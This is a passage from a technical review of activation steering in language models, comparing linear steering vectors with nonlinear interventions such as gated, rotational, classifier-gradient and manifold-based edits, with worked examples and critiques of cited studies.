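Xun also argues that a transplant is not a realistic standard for a method of release, because a usable method must construct its edit from the suppressed prompt alone. But the per-instance direction did not meet this requirement either, because it depended on the contrast run, the same kind of run that supplies a transplant. The position-specific differences were available at that point, but the averaging discarded them.

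Anyone who has that second run can also read the released answer directly from it. A position-specific edit can therefore help explain why the vector failed, but it has little practical use while it depends on the second run. A practical method would have to predict the necessary changes from the suppressed run, or apply the same set of changes to every prompt. It is unknown whether an affine function can predict the changes well enough.

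One of Xun's preliminary results hints that it might not. Xun trained classifiers to distinguish types of world from the model's activations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small neural network reached 0.96, while a linear classifier reached only 0.70 to 0.74. But recognising a type of world is a different task from changing an answer. The network also scored only 0.02 to 0.29 on CLadder worlds, so it mostly ranked them the wrong way round. Finally, Xun's standard features for comparing activations are averages over positions, which may have made the information harder for a linear classifier to read.

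### Explanations still standing

The run with zeroed records should come first, because the other results are hard to interpret without knowing what complete release looks like on these worlds.

| Possible reason for the shortfall | Cheapest test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold was out of reach | Set the observational records to zero in the 50 worlds and fit the regression line | The intercept is above 0.08 |
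| Other sites also control the answer in these worlds | Transplant the observation positions at one layer in the same 50 worlds | The answers remain far from those in the zeroed run |
| Pooling removed necessary differences between positions | Compare that transplant with the pooled direction at the same layer | The transplant releases the behaviour and the pooled direction does not |
| The difference between averages was a poor choice of shared vector | Optimise one shared vector on other worlds, then test it on these | The optimised vector comes much closer to the zeroed run |
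| Additions at several layers accumulated | Add the pooled direction at one layer only | The answers come closer to the zeroed run than with additions at every layer |
| The dose was wrong | Try doses below 0.5 and well above 1, with control directions of equal length | Some dose brings the answers close to the zeroed run, and the controls do not |
| The necessary change depends nonlinearly on the suppressed activations | Train an affine map and a nonlinear one to predict the position-specific differences | Only the nonlinear predictions release the behaviour in new worlds |

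## How do linear directions fail in larger language models?

Several of the possible reasons for Xun's shortfall also occur in language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. Some vectors track a property that later layers barely use. Others help on some prompts and hurt on others, or backfire when applied too strongly. These failures look much the same, since editing the activations does not produce the behaviour, but they need different remedies.

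### Detecting without controlling

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model often invents an answer, even though, from layer 5 of 26 onwards, a linear probe on its activations perfectly separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones. Part of this task is easy, since the length of the name's input vector, before any layer has run, already gives 83% accuracy. But the output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones almost perfectly, so the activations seem to track how familiar a name is.

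Galeone and colleagues built two directions for detecting invented entities. One was a difference in means, and the other came from the model's output matrix, which has a row for each token. Adding a token's row to the final activation generally raises that token's score. They averaged the rows of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". They built a controlling direction the same way, from words typical of declining to answer and words typical of complying.

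The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The controlling direction had a cosine of 0.12 (an angle of about 83°) with the word-based detecting direction and −0.06 with the difference in means. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

Both directions detect almost perfectly, but adding the difference in means made the model invent more answers. Adding the word-based detecting direction in layers 20 to 25 partly worked. Invented answers fell from about 70% to about 40% of 100 questions about invented entities, and the model did not decline any of 50 questions about real ones.

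The two directions that detect the distinction are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.11. The distinction can therefore be read along more than one direction, and later layers need not use all of them.

In Gemma, the component along the detecting direction is also small. Near the last layer, where the model is about to repeat part of the entity's name, the rest of the activation is about 12 times as large. Removing the component left the prediction essentially unchanged. However, the imbalance is even greater for real entities, so it cannot by itself explain why the model invents answers.

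*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives another example of information that does not show in the output. Ramnauth and Scassellati told Llama-3.1-8B to avoid a concept and analysed only the responses that did. At the last token in layer 3, a probe's score for the concept was 0.28 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for prompts that never mentioned it. Averaging activations over all tokens gave larger effects, but those tokens include the forbidden word. Finding a suppressed concept in the activations is therefore weak evidence that a vector built from the probe would release it.

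### One vector that does both

Galeone and colleagues also found a behaviour that a single vector both detects and controls. When they asked Gemma for JSON, a structured data format, it always wrapped the output in marks that display it as code. It always omitted the marks when the prompt told it to, so the clean format is a suppressed behaviour. They subtracted the output-matrix row for the code mark from the row for the opening brace, and the resulting direction separated wrapped from clean runs. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 at a dose of 3.5 removed the marks from every response, and all the responses were still valid and correct. Below a dose of 2.5, the marks always stayed.

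None of 100 random directions of the same length removed the marks, nor did any of ten directions built from irrelevant word pairs. Transplanting activations from clean runs into the same layers worked in all ten attempts. A site where a transplant succeeds can therefore respond fully to one vector, unlike the site in Xun's small transformer. The task was very simple, though, with 32 arithmetic questions and a behaviour that depended on which of two tokens the model wrote first.

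### Rotating the detecting direction

For invented entities, Galeone and colleagues tried to improve the word-based detecting direction by rotating it 15° towards the controlling one:

d_rot = cos(15°) · d_det + sin(15°) · d_⊥ ≈ 0.97 d_det + 0.26 d_⊥.

Here d_det is the detecting direction and d_⊥ is the part of the controlling direction perpendicular to it. The result is still one fixed vector, so this remedy is also a linear direction.

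They tested it on a harder set of questions. The model declined to answer 60% of the 30 questions about plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", up from 13%. It declined 73% of the 30 questions about more obvious inventions, up from 40%. It wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real entities.

This test cannot show that the rotation helped, because it did not include the unrotated direction. An earlier comparison on 20 invented entities did include it. The model declined 12 questions without an edit, 17 with the detecting direction, 18 with the 15° rotation and 16 with d_⊥ alone. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that such small differences are within sampling noise, and the figures show no sign that the detecting direction steers worse than the controlling one. They report random-direction steering controls only for output format, so it is unclear how much a random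 vector of the same length would have changed the answers about invented entities.

### Why the cosine does not predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues found that a low cosine between detecting and controlling directions does not predict that steering will fail. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they tested, from three families, but the models behaved very differently. Llama declined every question about an invented entity, Qwen declined about 40%, and Gemma usually invented an answer. For output format, a difference-in-means direction was also nearly at right angles to the vector that worked.

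Galeone and colleagues suggest checking whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. They compared only two behaviours, and detection scored about 1 for output format and 0.7 for invented entities, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They still regard the consistent cosine as a signature of the gap between detection and control, but it may come from their word lists. "I" counts positively in both directions and "The" counts negatively in both, while "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. The detecting direction averages five words on each side and the controlling direction four. If all the rows of the output matrix had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the cosine would be

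(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) ≈ 0.11.

Real rows are not at right angles, so this is a rough guide. But Galeone and colleagues used the same lists for every model, so the overlap alone could produce a value close to 0.12 in each.

### Removing a direction can make behaviour worse

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tried to correct an error by removing a decodable signal that seemed to cause it. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, language models in the Pythia family go through a phase in which they give the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model gave the correct name the higher probability on only 31.7% of 300 prompts, when guessing would give 50%.

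Dahiya and Blondin fitted a direction that indicates whether a name has already appeared, using the activations at the name's second mention. If this direction caused the error, subtracting it should have helped, but the model did worse the more of it they subtracted.

| Multiple of the direction subtracted | Correct name preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
| 0.5 | 29.7% |
| 1 | 29.0% |
| 2 | 27.0% |
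| 4 | 23.0% |

As controls, Dahiya and Blondin subtracted random directions, a direction at right angles to the fitted one, and a direction fitted after shuffling the labels. These all left the model's choices roughly unchanged, so the loss of correct choices was specific to the fitted direction. The signal apparently helped the model a little, even though the model's answers were mostly wrong. They fitted and tested the direction on the same prompts, and the first step in the table loses only six correct choices, so the steady trend is better evidence than any single row.

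The position they edited did matter. Dahiya and Blondin measured preference as the correct name's score minus the repeated name's. When they replaced the whole activation at the second mention, in layers 3 to 5, with one from a prompt without the repetition, the average preference rose from −0.75 to 0.20. Random vectors of the same length raised it to 0.17. The replacement therefore worked by destroying something at that position, and what replaced it hardly mattered. A successful transplant could have the same explanation unless the experimenter also tries random replacements. When a behaviour is suppressed, as in Xun's case, removing whatever suppresses it may be enough to release it.

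Part of the error came from 21 attention heads, spread over ten layers, that copied the repeated name. Replacing their outputs at the end of the sentence with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the preference score by 0.80 (95% interval 0.53 to 1.13). In a separate comparison, 200 sets of similar heads had almost no effect. Subtracting one direction at the second mention is a much narrower edit, and it targeted whether a name had repeated, but the harmful information was which name to copy.

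### When prompts need different vectors

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual prompts. Braun studied difference-in-means vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors tended to steer a behaviour more reliably when the activation differences for individual training examples pointed in nearly the same direction as their average, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along that direction.

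To see why agreement matters, suppose one prompt needs the change (4, 1) and another needs (−2, 1). The average change is (1, 1). Adding it moves the first prompt roughly the right way (cosine 0.86) but moves the second partly backwards (cosine −0.32). Increasing the dose strengthens both effects.

Braun also compared vectors built from seven types of training prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and the seven types tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Poor prompt wording is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

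Braun concludes that adding a fixed vector is too simple when the model represents the behaviour nonlinearly. This is plausible, but noisy training examples could also explain low agreement. Even if prompts do need different changes, an affine edit might supply them. Low agreement is a good reason to stop using one vector for every prompt, but weaker evidence that only a nonlinear intervention will work.

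### Curvature and reversed effects

A vector can also backfire because the model's response bends. Suppose we move an activation a distance t along some direction and measure a loss, which falls as the intended behaviour becomes more likely. For small t, the loss changes by about

gt + ½ct²,

where g is the initial slope and c is the curvature. If g = −1 and c = 4, moving by 0.25 lowers the loss by 0.125, but moving by 1 raises it by 1. If c is only 0.1, moving by 1 lowers the loss by 0.95. A sharply curved direction can therefore help at a low dose and hurt at a higher one.

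Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimated this curvature in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their loss depended on the probability that a response would begin with a particular word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. For each model, layer and behaviour, they used 12 prompts to find the 15 most sharply curved directions. They split the difference-in-means vector into the part that lay along those directions and the rest. The sharp part made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Removing a share ε of the squared length leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is √(1 − ε), which is at least 0.97 here.

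Azizi and colleagues then steered with the sharp part alone. They tested 27 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, covering sentiment, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's mistakes) and toxicity. The model favoured the opposite of the intended first word on 53% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the combination.

That is less striking than it sounds, because random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions. The measure counts every input where the unwanted word is more likely than the intended one, even if steering did not cause this. The test also scaled the sharp part up to the full length of the original vector. The sharp part has 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, or about 10% to 22% of its length, so this made it roughly 4.5 to 10 times larger.

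Longer responses provide better evidence. Vectors without their sharp part outperformed the original vectors in all 19 comparisons on sentiment and sycophancy. In one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. The sycophancy results were more modest. The original vectors had made the model less honest, and removing the sharp part mainly reduced this loss of honesty. In a larger run with 200 responses per condition, the gains ranged from about 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

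In a test on Llama, removing the sharp part also brought the model's word probabilities three to four times closer to those of the unsteered model. Some of the improvement may come from disturbing the model less. If so, scaling down the original vector might work as well.

Azizi and colleagues attribute the reversals to later layers, which amplify the sharp directions strongly and in ways that vary from input to input. But their curvature estimate is an average over prompts, so it does not measure that variation. The vector that remains after removing the sharp part is also the same for every input. If it works, a better linear direction was enough to fix the original failure, even though the reason it is better lies in the model's nonlinear response.

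### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering can also push activations outside the set that the model produces from text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that there is almost never a prompt that produces exactly the same activation as steering. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so the activations that text can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. For example, if text could produce only the values 1.2, 3.5 and 7.1, adding a random number to 1.2 would have zero probability of giving exactly one of those values.

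Real steering vectors are not random, because experimenters compute them from the model itself, and the proof has to account for this. Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. For common architectures, this function equals its own Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. One set of weights with a positive distance is enough to rule out the first case, and they construct such weights for difference-in-means vectors. Someone could design a vector that reaches a natural activation at one token position, but the match would almost surely fail at the next.

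These theorems do not establish how far the steered activation is from a natural one. In the example, adding 0.001 to 1.2 gives a value that no prompt produces, but the model may treat it as it treats 1.2. The theorems do not cover outputs either, and many different activations lead to the same next word. Mishra and colleagues at one point summarise their result as showing that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, which does not follow. In the JSON experiment, an added vector and an ordinary instruction both removed the code marks, although their activations almost certainly differed. Mishra and colleagues also give a sounder, practical warning that success with a vector does not prove that some prompt would have the same effect.

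Non-surjectivity also cannot explain why particular vectors fail, since it applies equally to vectors that work. Distance from normal activations is more likely to matter. When Galeone and colleagues raised the dose too far, Gemma repeated "Paris" and Llama repeated a fragment of "Tokyo", while Qwen stayed coherent at every dose they tried. The doses that worked were 21% of the typical length of a late-layer activation in Gemma, 6% in Llama and 2% in Qwen. A dose that is safe in one model may therefore be too high for another.

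### Which failures need more than a better vector?

The clearest evidence that a vector is wrong is that a different fixed vector works at the same site. In the Galeone and Azizi studies, difference-in-means vectors sometimes steered backwards while another fixed vector steered the right way. Xun's directions were also differences in means, so these results strengthen the case for trying an optimised vector in the model Xun studied before a nonlinear intervention. Dahiya and Blondin also clearly subtracted the wrong direction, although they did not find a fixed vector that corrected the error.

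Low agreement between the changes that individual prompts need suggests that the right change depends on the input. Xun's ungated test computed such a change for every prompt, so Braun's agreement measure would take little computation there. Xun's per-instance directions barely improved on the fixed one, which is evidence against differences between prompts being the main problem, unless pooling had removed those differences.

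One fixed vector can steer a model successfully when probe accuracy is high, the cosine similarity between the detecting and controlling directions is low, and there is no matching prompt. Gemma's output format is an example. These three observations therefore do not favour either explanation.

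## Which nonlinear interventions exist, and how do they work?

A fixed vector fails when the same change helps in one context and hurts in another. Several methods make the edit depend on the activation, though some of them are affine.

### When a fixed push cannot work

Suppose a model's output is the sign of c × z, where c is the context and z is a number an experimenter can edit. The experimenter wants a positive output and tries adding 1 to z.

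| c | z | Output before | Output after adding 1 to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | Negative | Positive |
| −1 | 0.5 | Negative | Negative |
| −1 | −0.5 | Positive | Negative |

The push works in the first case, does nothing in the second and does harm in the third. A larger push gives the same three outputs, and subtracting from z has the same problem with the contexts reversed.

An affine edit solves this. Replacing z with z + c gives 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the output is positive in all three cases. In general, c(z + λc) = cz + λc², which is positive for any nonzero c if λ is large enough. Adding a fixed vector also works if it can change the context as well. For example, adding 10 to both z and c makes both positive, but the model can no longer distinguish the contexts.

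For every affine edit of z to fail, the context must be more complicated. Let c be the product of two numbers, c₁ and c₂, each of which is 1 or −1, and start from the same z in all four contexts. An affine edit changes z to pc₁ + qc₂ + s, where s collects everything that does not vary with the context. When c₁ and c₂ agree, the new z must be positive. Its two possible values, s + p + q and s − p − q, average to s, so s must be positive. When c₁ and c₂ differ, the new z must be negative. Its two possible values, s + p − q and s − p + q, also average to s, so s must be negative. Since s cannot be both, no affine edit of z works, but adding a large multiple of c₁c₂ does. An experimenter who tried only fixed vectors could not tell this model from the simpler one.

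### Features that are not single directions

Days of the week are the best-known example in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days around a circle in calendar order. To test whether models use the circle, they gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then replaced the circular coordinates of the day in the prompt with those of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

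When the days of the week lie on a circle, adding the same vector to each day cannot move every day to the next. If Monday is at 0° and each later day is another 51.4° round, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at 206°, gives a point at about 165°, which is closest to Thursday. Rotating by 51.4° advances every day correctly, but a rotation is multiplication by a matrix, so this edit is affine. The edit that Engels and colleagues used is also affine, because it always gives the same point for a given target day. They acknowledge that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace, though that subspace has more than one dimension.

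A stronger counterexample comes from recurrent neural networks, an older architecture that reads one token at a time and stores what it remembers in a single vector. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024) trained such networks to memorise and repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks stored symbols along the same directions at every position in the sequence and used magnitude to distinguish the positions.

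In a simplified version, the symbols are 1 and −1, and the network stores the first symbol plus a tenth of the second. The sequence (1, 1) becomes 1.1, (1, −1) becomes 0.9, (−1, 1) becomes −0.9 and (−1, −1) becomes −1.1. Setting the second symbol to 1 means changing 0.9 to 1.1 and leaving 1.1 alone. An affine function that sends both numbers to 1.1 must send every number to 1.1, including −1.1, which changes the first symbol from −1 to 1. The network avoids this problem by outputting the first symbol, subtracting it from the stored number and then reading the second symbol from the remainder.

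Csordás and colleagues tried to change symbols in three ways. Two were linear and exchanged a learned subspace of the memory vector, either for a single symbol or for a pair of neighbours. The third used

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old),

where e_new and e_old are learned vectors for the new and old symbols, s_j is a learned scale for position j, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

| Size of memory vector | Single-symbol subspace | Pair subspace | Scaled edit |
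|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the scaled edit worked. However, once the experimenter supplies the old symbol and its position, the edit just adds a vector. The nonlinear part is finding the old symbol from the hidden state h alone. The scaled edit also reached 94% in the largest network, where the linear edits worked perfectly, so a nonlinear edit can succeed without showing that the representation is nonlinear. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could store information this way but did not test it.

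### Six kinds of edit

Nonlinear interventions differ in what the experimenter must fit and how far they depart from an affine edit. Some are piecewise affine, meaning they apply a separate affine function in each of several regions of activation space.

| Family | Edit | What the experimenter fits | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable dose or gate | h + g(h)v | A vector v and a detector g | Piecewise affine if g is an on/off switch, otherwise usually nonlinear |
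| Rotation | Turn h towards a direction, keeping its length | The direction | Linear for a fixed angle in a fixed plane, nonlinear for a fixed target angle |
| Classifier gradient | h + α∇g(h) | A nonlinear classifier g | Piecewise affine for one step with a common type of classifier |
| Curved surface | Move h along a fitted curve or surface | The surface and a path on it | Nonlinear |
| Invertible map | f⁻¹(f(h) + v) | The map f and a vector v | Affine if f is affine |
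| Transport or flow | Move one set of activations onto another | The map or a velocity field | Often affine for transport, usually nonlinear for flows |

### Changing the dose

The simplest change to ordinary steering is to keep the same vector but vary its strength, as Vogels and colleagues do. A gate sets the strength based on an estimate of whether the edit is needed.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, attach a gate to any existing edit T:

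h′ = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h).

The gate g(h) lies between 0 and 1. If T adds λv, the formula reduces to h + g(h)λv. Each layer has its own gate, trained with logistic regression to distinguish text that shows an unwanted behaviour from neutral text. The gate is applied separately to each token. In the paper's experiments on reducing toxicity, gating improved the trade-off between removing toxic text and preserving the model's other abilities.

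Each gate's training differs somewhat from its use in two ways. The gate learns from activations averaged over a whole text but acts on individual tokens, whose activations may be quite different from the average. It also learns from unedited activations, but in use its input may already contain edits from earlier layers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured their results with these differences present, so they were evidently tolerable for toxicity. In Xun's experiment, the gate never fired on the worlds it was meant for.

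A gate is also better at preventing harm than at releasing behaviour. In the c × z example, a gate that closes when c is negative protects the third case, but the second case stays negative because z would have to fall and the vector can only raise it. Releasing the behaviour there would require a dose that can change sign.

### Rotating the activation

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Rotation methods keep the length. Let s be a direction of length 1, let r be the length of h, and let w be the part of h perpendicular to s, rescaled to length 1. To give the result a chosen cosine γ with s, the edit is

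h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²)·w).

Take s = (1, 0), γ = 0.8 and h = (3, 4), which has length 5. Here w = (0, 1), so the rotation gives 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). Adding 2.33s to h gives (5.33, 4), which points the same way but has length 6.67. For h = (0, 5), the rotation again gives (4, 3), but reaching the same angle by addition takes 6.67s. Rotating to a target angle is therefore the same as choosing a separate dose of s for every token and then rescaling the result to its original length.

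Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, used this equivalence to test whether the length matters. They studied truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers could recognise these attributes almost as well from an activation's direction as from the full activation, but barely better than chance from its length. However, keeping the length fixed made strongly steered models less fluent. At γ = 0.7, Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the length by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2, and 1.2 gave the best fluency in every test split. It reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by up to a factor of 1.8, with little change in the steered attribute. Since 1.2 was the largest value they tried, a longer activation might have done better.

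One possible reason is that later layers add their outputs to the activation itself, not to a normalised copy. The same output turns a short vector further than a long one, so the edited activation's length affects how much those layers can turn it.

Rotation does not solve the problem of context, because it moves every activation towards the same s. In the c × z example, it would still push z upwards when c is negative.

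### Following a classifier's gradient

A classifier can supply a different edit direction for each activation. The experimenter trains the classifier to recognise the intended behaviour, then moves each activation along the gradient of the classifier's score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest.

Here is a classifier for the c × z example:

g(c, z) = |c + z| − |c − z|.

Its score has the same sign as cz, because (c + z)² − (c − z)² = 4cz. When |c| > |z|, the score is 2z if c is positive and −2z if c is negative. The gradient is then (0, 2) or (0, −2), so a step of half the gradient adds 1 to z or subtracts 1 from it.

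| c | z before | Score before | Gradient | z after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | (0, 2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −1 | (0, −2) | −0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 1 | (0, −2) | −1.5 | 2 |

The output is now positive in all three cases. Each step adds a fixed vector that depends on which of the classifier's regions the activation is in. The same holds for any network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero, because such a network is affine within each region. One gradient step is therefore a piecewise affine edit. Over several steps, an activation can cross into other regions, where the steps add different vectors.

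Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, call their version K-Steering. Its classifier has two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs and gives a score for each of several attributes. The update is

h′ = h − α∇L(h),

where the loss L is the average score of the unwanted attributes minus that of the wanted ones. They tested six conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and ten styles of debate in Llama and OLMo. Their linear baselines were difference-in-means vectors and a method that learns a library of 256 vectors.

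Oozeer and colleagues tuned the dose the same way for all three methods. For each combination of attributes, they searched for the largest dose at which another language model still judged the text coherent. They measured success by how much steering raised the probability of the target attribute, according to a separate classifier on the final layer. For single tones, K-Steering raised it by 0.17 to 0.46 and difference in means by 0.11 to 0.24. For three tones at once, neither method raised it by more than 0.09.

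This measure may favour K-Steering because the classifier that scored the results had the same architecture and training procedure as the one that steered the model, though it was trained on different data. A language model that judged the text directly scored K-Steering higher in 10 of 15 comparisons, sometimes by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. These comparisons used the attributes where the classifier showed the largest differences between the two methods, so they probably overstate the typical difference. When Oozeer and colleagues applied both methods at every layer, each method won on two of six pairs of debate styles, and they tied on the other two.

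K-Steering can only be as good as its classifier, and a step that raises the classifier's score may not change the model's behaviour. Oozeer and colleagues trained the classifier on the last token but applied it at every position, and it may be less reliable at the others. *ORBIT* (2026) lists the classifier's fixed set of attributes as another practical limit.

### Moving along a curved surface

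If activations for related concepts lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through points where activations do not normally occur. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along a curve for days of the week. The line connects the average activations for two days, such as Tuesday and Friday, while the curve is fitted smoothly through the averages for all seven. The model's output probabilities stay close to those it normally produces when steering follows the curve, but not when it follows the line.

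The two paths begin and end at the same points, so the choice between them matters only for intermediate outputs. An experimenter who only wants the output to be Friday can add the full difference between the endpoints.

The intermediate points may not mean much either. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the activation slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, where neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted. Moving it out of the plane of the circle, along the difference between early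 and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. A smooth curve can therefore fit the observed activations well even though the model does not use most of the points on it.

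The case for nonlinear interventions is stronger in image models. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) fitted a curve to activations for hair ranging from straight to wavy. Extending the curve produced curly and coily hair, while a straight line overshot and produced visual artefacts. Even so, a straight line accounted for 75% to 90% of the variation along the curves for attributes such as hair curliness.

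For behaviours with no natural order, an experimenter must find the surface another way. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) recovers it from unlabelled activations. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomial kernel principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. The polynomial version does the same after expanding each activation to include powers and products of its entries. With degree 2, the activation (c, z) gains the features c², z² and cz. A straight step that raises cz in the expanded space becomes a context-dependent step in the original one.

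Their procedure has four steps:

1. It converts h to coordinates φ(h) in the expanded space.
2. It adds αu, where u is the difference between the averages of the two classes in that space, rescaled to length 1.
3. It converts the result back with an approximate inverse, ψ.
4. It restores whatever part of h the two conversions lost.

Together these steps amount to

h′ = h + ψ(φ(h) + αu) − ψ(φ(h)).

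The third step is the weak point. If c² and z² are both 1, cz must be 1 or −1, but moving in the expanded space can easily make it 0.3. No activation has those coordinates, so ψ has to return one that matches them only approximately, and that activation may not produce the behaviour.

Raval and colleagues compared this method with difference-in-means vectors in two small models. For the first four behaviours in the table, the models chose between two answers, and the score is the largest rise in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. Corrigibility means willingness to accept correction. For the four tones, another language model scored open-ended responses, and the figures are gains on a 100-point scale.

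| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
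| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball beat the linear vector in seven of the eight comparisons on two-choice questions. On tone, the linear vector won four, Curveball won three and they tied once. The main text describes no dose search like the one for K-Steering. Trying the same values of α for both methods would not tune them equally, because a step of length 1 in the expanded space can change the activation by a much larger or smaller amount. In Phi, the linear vectors barely affected any of the two-choice answers but changed tones by 61 to 90 points. Either too low a dose on the two-choice questions or a real difference in how the model represents these behaviours could produce that pattern.

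Raval and colleagues also offer geometric evidence that activation space is curved. They train a model that compresses activations into a few coordinates, then divide the distance between two activations along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates. They treat ratios other than 1 as evidence against linearity, but a flat surface can also produce such ratios. If the compression halves every coordinate of a flat surface, the ratio is 2 everywhere, and if it shrinks some directions more than others, the ratio varies from pair to pair.

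Their clustering analysis is more useful. They grouped the activations for corrigibility and found that the groups needed different vectors. That is a reason to let the edit depend on the activation, but adding one vector per group might be enough.

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev and Pham, 2026) also uses kernels, editing each activation according to where it lies relative to examples with and without the behaviour. With a linear kernel, the method reduces to difference in means. Abdullaev and Pham report that their method matches or outperforms existing methods on tasks including refusal and image style.

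### Invertible maps, transport and flows

An exact inverse would avoid Curveball's compromise. The experimenter learns an invertible map f, edits f(h) and maps the result back:

h′ = f⁻¹(f(h) + v).

If f is affine, so that f(h) = Mh + m, then f⁻¹(f(h) + v) = h + M⁻¹v, which is ordinary vector addition. Any advantage over vector addition must therefore come from the nonlinearity of f. But a flexible f can also fit patterns that the model does not use.

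Transport methods fit a map that turns a collection of activations without the behaviour into a collection with it. Linear-AcT fits a separate map for each entry of the activation, using h_i′ = ω_i h_i + β_i. If an entry has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 without the behaviour, and mean 4 and standard deviation 2 with it, the map is 2h_i + 2. LinEAS uses the same kind of map but fits the maps for all layers jointly. Both methods use affine maps, and conceptors, which represent a concept by a matrix computed from how its activations vary, are linear maps.

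A flow moves each activation in many small steps along a learned velocity field, dh/dt = u(h, t). The flow is nonlinear unless u is affine in h, so it can bend and stretch different regions of activation space differently.

Matching whole collections of activations can mix up individual prompts, just as matching their averages can. Optimal transport chooses the assignment with the smallest total squared distance. In the earlier example, the suppressed activations of prompts P and Q were (0, 1) and (2, 1), and their released activations were (5, 5) and (3, 5). The total squared distance is 41 + 17 = 58 for the correct assignment and 25 + 25 = 50 for the swapped one, so optimal transport swaps them. The edited activations then match the released ones perfectly as a collection, but each prompt gets the other's released activation. A flow that learns only from the two collections has the same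 problem.

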